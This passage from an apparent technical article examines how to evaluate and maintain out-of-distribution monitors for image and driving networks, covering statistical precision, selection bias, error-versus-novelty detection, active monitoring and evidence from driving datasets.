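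Yang and colleagues also propose testing monitors on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, so a monitor's AUROC should be about 50%. With five such networks, however, the monitors still tended to flag blurry images and accept noisy ones. A good result on blurry images may therefore reflect simple properties of the images rather than anything the network learned.

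### How precise a test result is

Suppose a monitor has a true detection rate of 90% and the test contains 200 OOD inputs. The measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) = 2.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of ±4.2 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many inputs. The formula fails when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the monitor detects all 200 inputs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although a monitor that misses 1.5% of such inputs would still have a 5% chance of detecting all 200.

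The formula also assumes independent inputs, which frames from a car's camera are not. If n frames come in groups of m from the same drive, and the results for two frames of one drive have a correlation of r, the test is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent frames. With 200 frames from five drives and r = 0.2, that is about 23 frames, and the interval grows to 12 points either way. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this error by resampling whole recordings. Their program draws recordings at random with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

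### Why the winner of a search looks too good

Suppose a program tests 19 monitors on 200 OOD inputs each, and all 19 have a true detection rate of 90%. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 19 results is on average 1.84 standard errors above the true rate. The monitor with the best result therefore appears to detect about 93.9% of OOD inputs, which is 3.9 points too high.

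In practice the bias is smaller because the program tests all monitors on the same inputs. If the sample contains many easy billboards, every monitor scores higher, but none gains an advantage over the others. Only inputs on which the monitors disagree affect which one is selected. If the results of every pair of monitors have a correlation of ρ, the expected bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it drops from 3.9 to about 2 points.

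*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) measured this kind of overlap among 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, one classifier in a pair was right and the other wrong on 15% of images, compared with 38% if their errors had been independent. If 19 monitors overlapped to the same degree, the bias would be about 3.9 · √(15/38) = 2.5 points.

The type of search also affects how much the selection can overfit the test inputs. For k candidates fixed in advance and n test inputs, Mania and colleagues give a limit on the error that is proportional to √(log k / n). Going from 19 to 1,900 candidates raises this limit by only 60%. If the search uses earlier results to pick new candidates, as Bayesian optimisation does, the error can in the worst case grow with √(k/n), and the same increase in candidates would make it ten times as large. They note that new test sets for well-known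 benchmarks have shown little or no such overfitting, so the worst case seems to be rare.

A fresh test set removes the bias completely. The selected monitor's luck was specific to the old inputs, so its expected result on new ones is its true rate of 90%, give or take the usual 4.2 points. A fresh set works only once, because if the developer tests five finalists on it and keeps the best, the winner's score is biased again.

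### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

All these tests count an alarm as correct if the input is OOD. Guérin and colleagues want monitors to catch the network's errors instead, and they tested how much the two targets differ. They trained monitors for networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. They paired each ID dataset with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with changed images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks. They used two architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios.

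Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect OOD monitor by using the true ID and OOD labels. Even this monitor missed errors, because networks misclassify some ordinary images too. With new classes as OOD data, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, and it did worse on changed images and attacks. It also rejected many correct answers. For example, doubling the brightness of CIFAR-10 images lowered the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that flags every brightened image discards about four correct answers for each wrong one.

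The share of errors that an OOD monitor misses depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a network misclassifies 5% of ordinary signs and every billboard counts as an error, it makes 1,050 errors on 1,000 signs and 1,000 billboards. A perfect OOD monitor, which flags only the billboards, catches 1,000 of those errors (95%). With 10 billboards instead of 1,000, the network makes 60 errors and the same monitor catches 10 (17%). An OOD monitor could therefore miss most errors on real roads, where anomalies are rare.

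Guérin and colleagues then compared six monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, and the results depended on whether the target was errors or OOD inputs. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was easier to see when the target was errors. The box monitor's lead may only mean that it raises more alarms. It has no threshold to adjust, whereas the other five used the thresholds that best balanced missed errors and false alarms on the test labels.

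They also suggest fitting a monitor without the misclassified training images. For a simple box monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

Yang and colleagues reply that finding new classes is still useful, for instance to collect images from which a system can learn, and that researchers should test the two abilities separately. They did so on ImageNet-1K with their own OOD set and 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for six of their nine monitors:

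| Monitor | Detecting new classes | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 65.7 |

The largest logit beats the softmax score by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but trails it by 2.8 points at detecting errors. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to misclassified ID images. The largest logit ranks these images as more normal than the softmax score does, which helps when the goal is to find new classes but hurts when it is to prevent errors. ReAct did poorly, contrary to Guérin and colleagues' findings, but Yang and colleagues used settings from the original papers without tuning them for each network.

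Another objection concerns images that show a known class but contain an artefact. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some artefacts make any prediction unreliable, so a monitor should reject the image. If the network happens to classify the image correctly, a test based on errors counts the rejection as a false alarm.

A developer can run both tests on the same labelled data. Errors are the better target for a monitor that makes a car slow down, and new classes are better for one that picks images for people to label. The program should also use the chosen target during the search. To target errors, it only has to move misclassified in-distribution images into the group that the monitor should flag.

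### When to select again

A monitor that passes the test can become unsuitable later. Retraining the network is the clearest reason to repeat the selection, since even a new random seed can change which monitor is best. The developer should keep the tuning data so that the program can repeat the search for each version of the network. The developer should also add new test data regularly, because using the same data to approve or reject every version gradually makes them part of the selection.

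The developer also needs to repeat both tests after changing the camera or lens, using images taken with the new equipment. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in slightly on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence. However, ReAct ranked the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the OOD images and the zoomed version as more normal than only 61.4%. According to *TrustLoRA* (2025), changes in the appearance of known classes make it harder to separate correct answers from errors, and known classes from new ones.

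A rising alarm rate is a warning sign that developers can detect without labels. With 10,000 ordinary inputs a day and a false alarm rate of 1%, a developer should expect 100 alarms a day. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so a day with 130 alarms deserves a closer look. Frames from the same drive aren't independent, so it's better to estimate the normal spread from the first few weeks of use.

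The developer then labels a sample of the alarms. If they show real anomalies, the monitor is working. If they show ordinary signs in snow, the developer can add snowy images to the calibration set and reset the threshold. If detection on the held-back OOD data has also worsened, the developer should run a new search. A sudden drop in alarms should also be checked, since a frozen camera may keep sending the same normal image.

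### Monitors that adapt in use

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, automate part of this maintenance with a method they call active monitoring. Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, a person labels the input, and the program uses the label to update the monitor or retrain a copy of the network.

Their monitor replaces the yes-or-no answer of the box monitor with a distance. For a cluster of training activations with centre c and a box that extends rᵢ from the centre along feature i, the distance of an input with activations p is

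d = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class and initially raises an alarm if d is above 1. Suppose the cluster's centre is (2, 10) and its box extends 1 from the centre in the first feature and 4 in the second. An input at (2.5, 15) is 0.5 from the centre in the first feature and 5 in the second. Dividing by the box's extents gives 0.5 and 1.25. The larger value is d, so d = 1.25 and the monitor raises an alarm.

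What happens next depends on the person's answer:

- If the network was right, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of alarms are correct, the program recomputes the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class part of the way towards d.
- If the input belongs to a new class, the program stores it. When it has enough examples, usually 5% of the size of an average class, it trains a copy of the network that also knows the new class, and extends the monitor.
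- If the copy's own precision falls below 95% of the original network's, the program retrains it on the data collected so far.

In the experiments, each network initially knew about half of the classes in its dataset, while the incoming images covered all of them. The person could answer questions about 5% of the images, or 10% for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

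| Dataset | Distance monitor | Box monitor | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81 | 60 | 71 |
| Clothing | 74 | 54 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 61 | 53 |
| German traffic signs | 67 | 70 | 75 |
| EMNIST | 81 | 71 | 69 |

The distance monitor ranked first on four of the five datasets. Lukina and colleagues call its result on traffic signs comparable to the others, although it is 8 points behind the softmax score. It learned only 42 of the 47 EMNIST classes, while the other monitors learned all 47. A monitor that makes fewer queries can have more correct alarms and still learn more slowly.

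These figures would be much worse if new classes were rare. When half of the inputs are new and 81% of alarms are correct, the monitor raises about 4.3 correct alarms for each false one. If only one input in 1,000 were new and the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 235 would be correct. This calculation is rough because the share of new inputs fell during the experiment as the networks learned. Lukina and colleagues name rare novelties as a case for future work.

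The method also learns only from inputs that trigger an alarm. If the monitor accepts an elephant as a stop sign, nobody labels the image and the mistake goes unrecorded. False alarms can only raise the thresholds, so the monitor may become too tolerant without anyone noticing. A developer could also have someone label a small random sample of accepted inputs. If 300 of them contain no errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is probably below 1%.

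Retraining the network took between 19 seconds and 6 minutes, and retraining the monitor took up to 41 minutes. The retrained copies were often much less accurate than networks trained on all classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 54% accuracy and the fully trained network 79%, though on traffic signs the difference was small, at 87% and 88%. Lukina and colleagues therefore use the copy to support the monitor, not to replace the original network. In an extended version, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) add a procedure that retrains the network before deployment and report that it improves detection without lowering accuracy.

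### Evidence from driving data and from users

Advani and colleagues tested monitors on two driving networks. LaneSegNet draws the lanes around a car, and a frame counts as a failure if the lanes are off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and a plan fails if it differs from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average. Advani and colleagues made all choices on training data and used the validation data only for the final results. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failures, in per cent:

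| What the monitor reads | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 78.0 | 86.8 |
| Outputs (for VAD, also the car's motion and the driving command) | 82.5 | 92.4 |
| Both | 81.1 | 91.7 |

These monitors were trained on labelled failures. Using the network's internal features gave no measurable gain over using its outputs, so a program should include simple output monitors among its candidates. Monitors that only measured how unusual VAD's image features were did little better than guessing, scoring 50.0% and 52.6% on a similar definition of failure that also counts collisions. This supports Guérin and colleagues' warning that unfamiliar inputs and errors are different things.

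The study also shows why results need to be broken down by driving situation. In one test, monitors had to predict whether the direction of VAD's path would be wrong by more than 10 degrees. The output monitor reached 92.2%, but the driving command alone, such as "turn left", reached 79.5%. Wrong directions are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. Within sharp turns, all monitors performed close to chance.

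The data were recorded on real roads, but neither VAD's plans nor the monitors' alarms affected a car. The results therefore can't show whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent an accident, or how drivers would react to false alarms.

There is even less evidence about users. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, found that automated and customisable monitoring is scarce and that the literature often overlooks practitioners' problems. The review covers all kinds of monitoring, including checks of data quality and fairness.

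There is little evidence that non-experts can use automatic selection tools successfully. The aviation engineer in the Monitizer paper is hypothetical, and the main experiments on Monitizer, MetaOOD and class hold-out tuning measured how well monitors detect anomalies, not whether a non-expert would set a sensible limit on false alarms, collect suitable OOD images or notice a reversed score. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers without monitoring experience a network and a selection tool, then comparing their monitors with those of experts on anomalies that neither group has seen.
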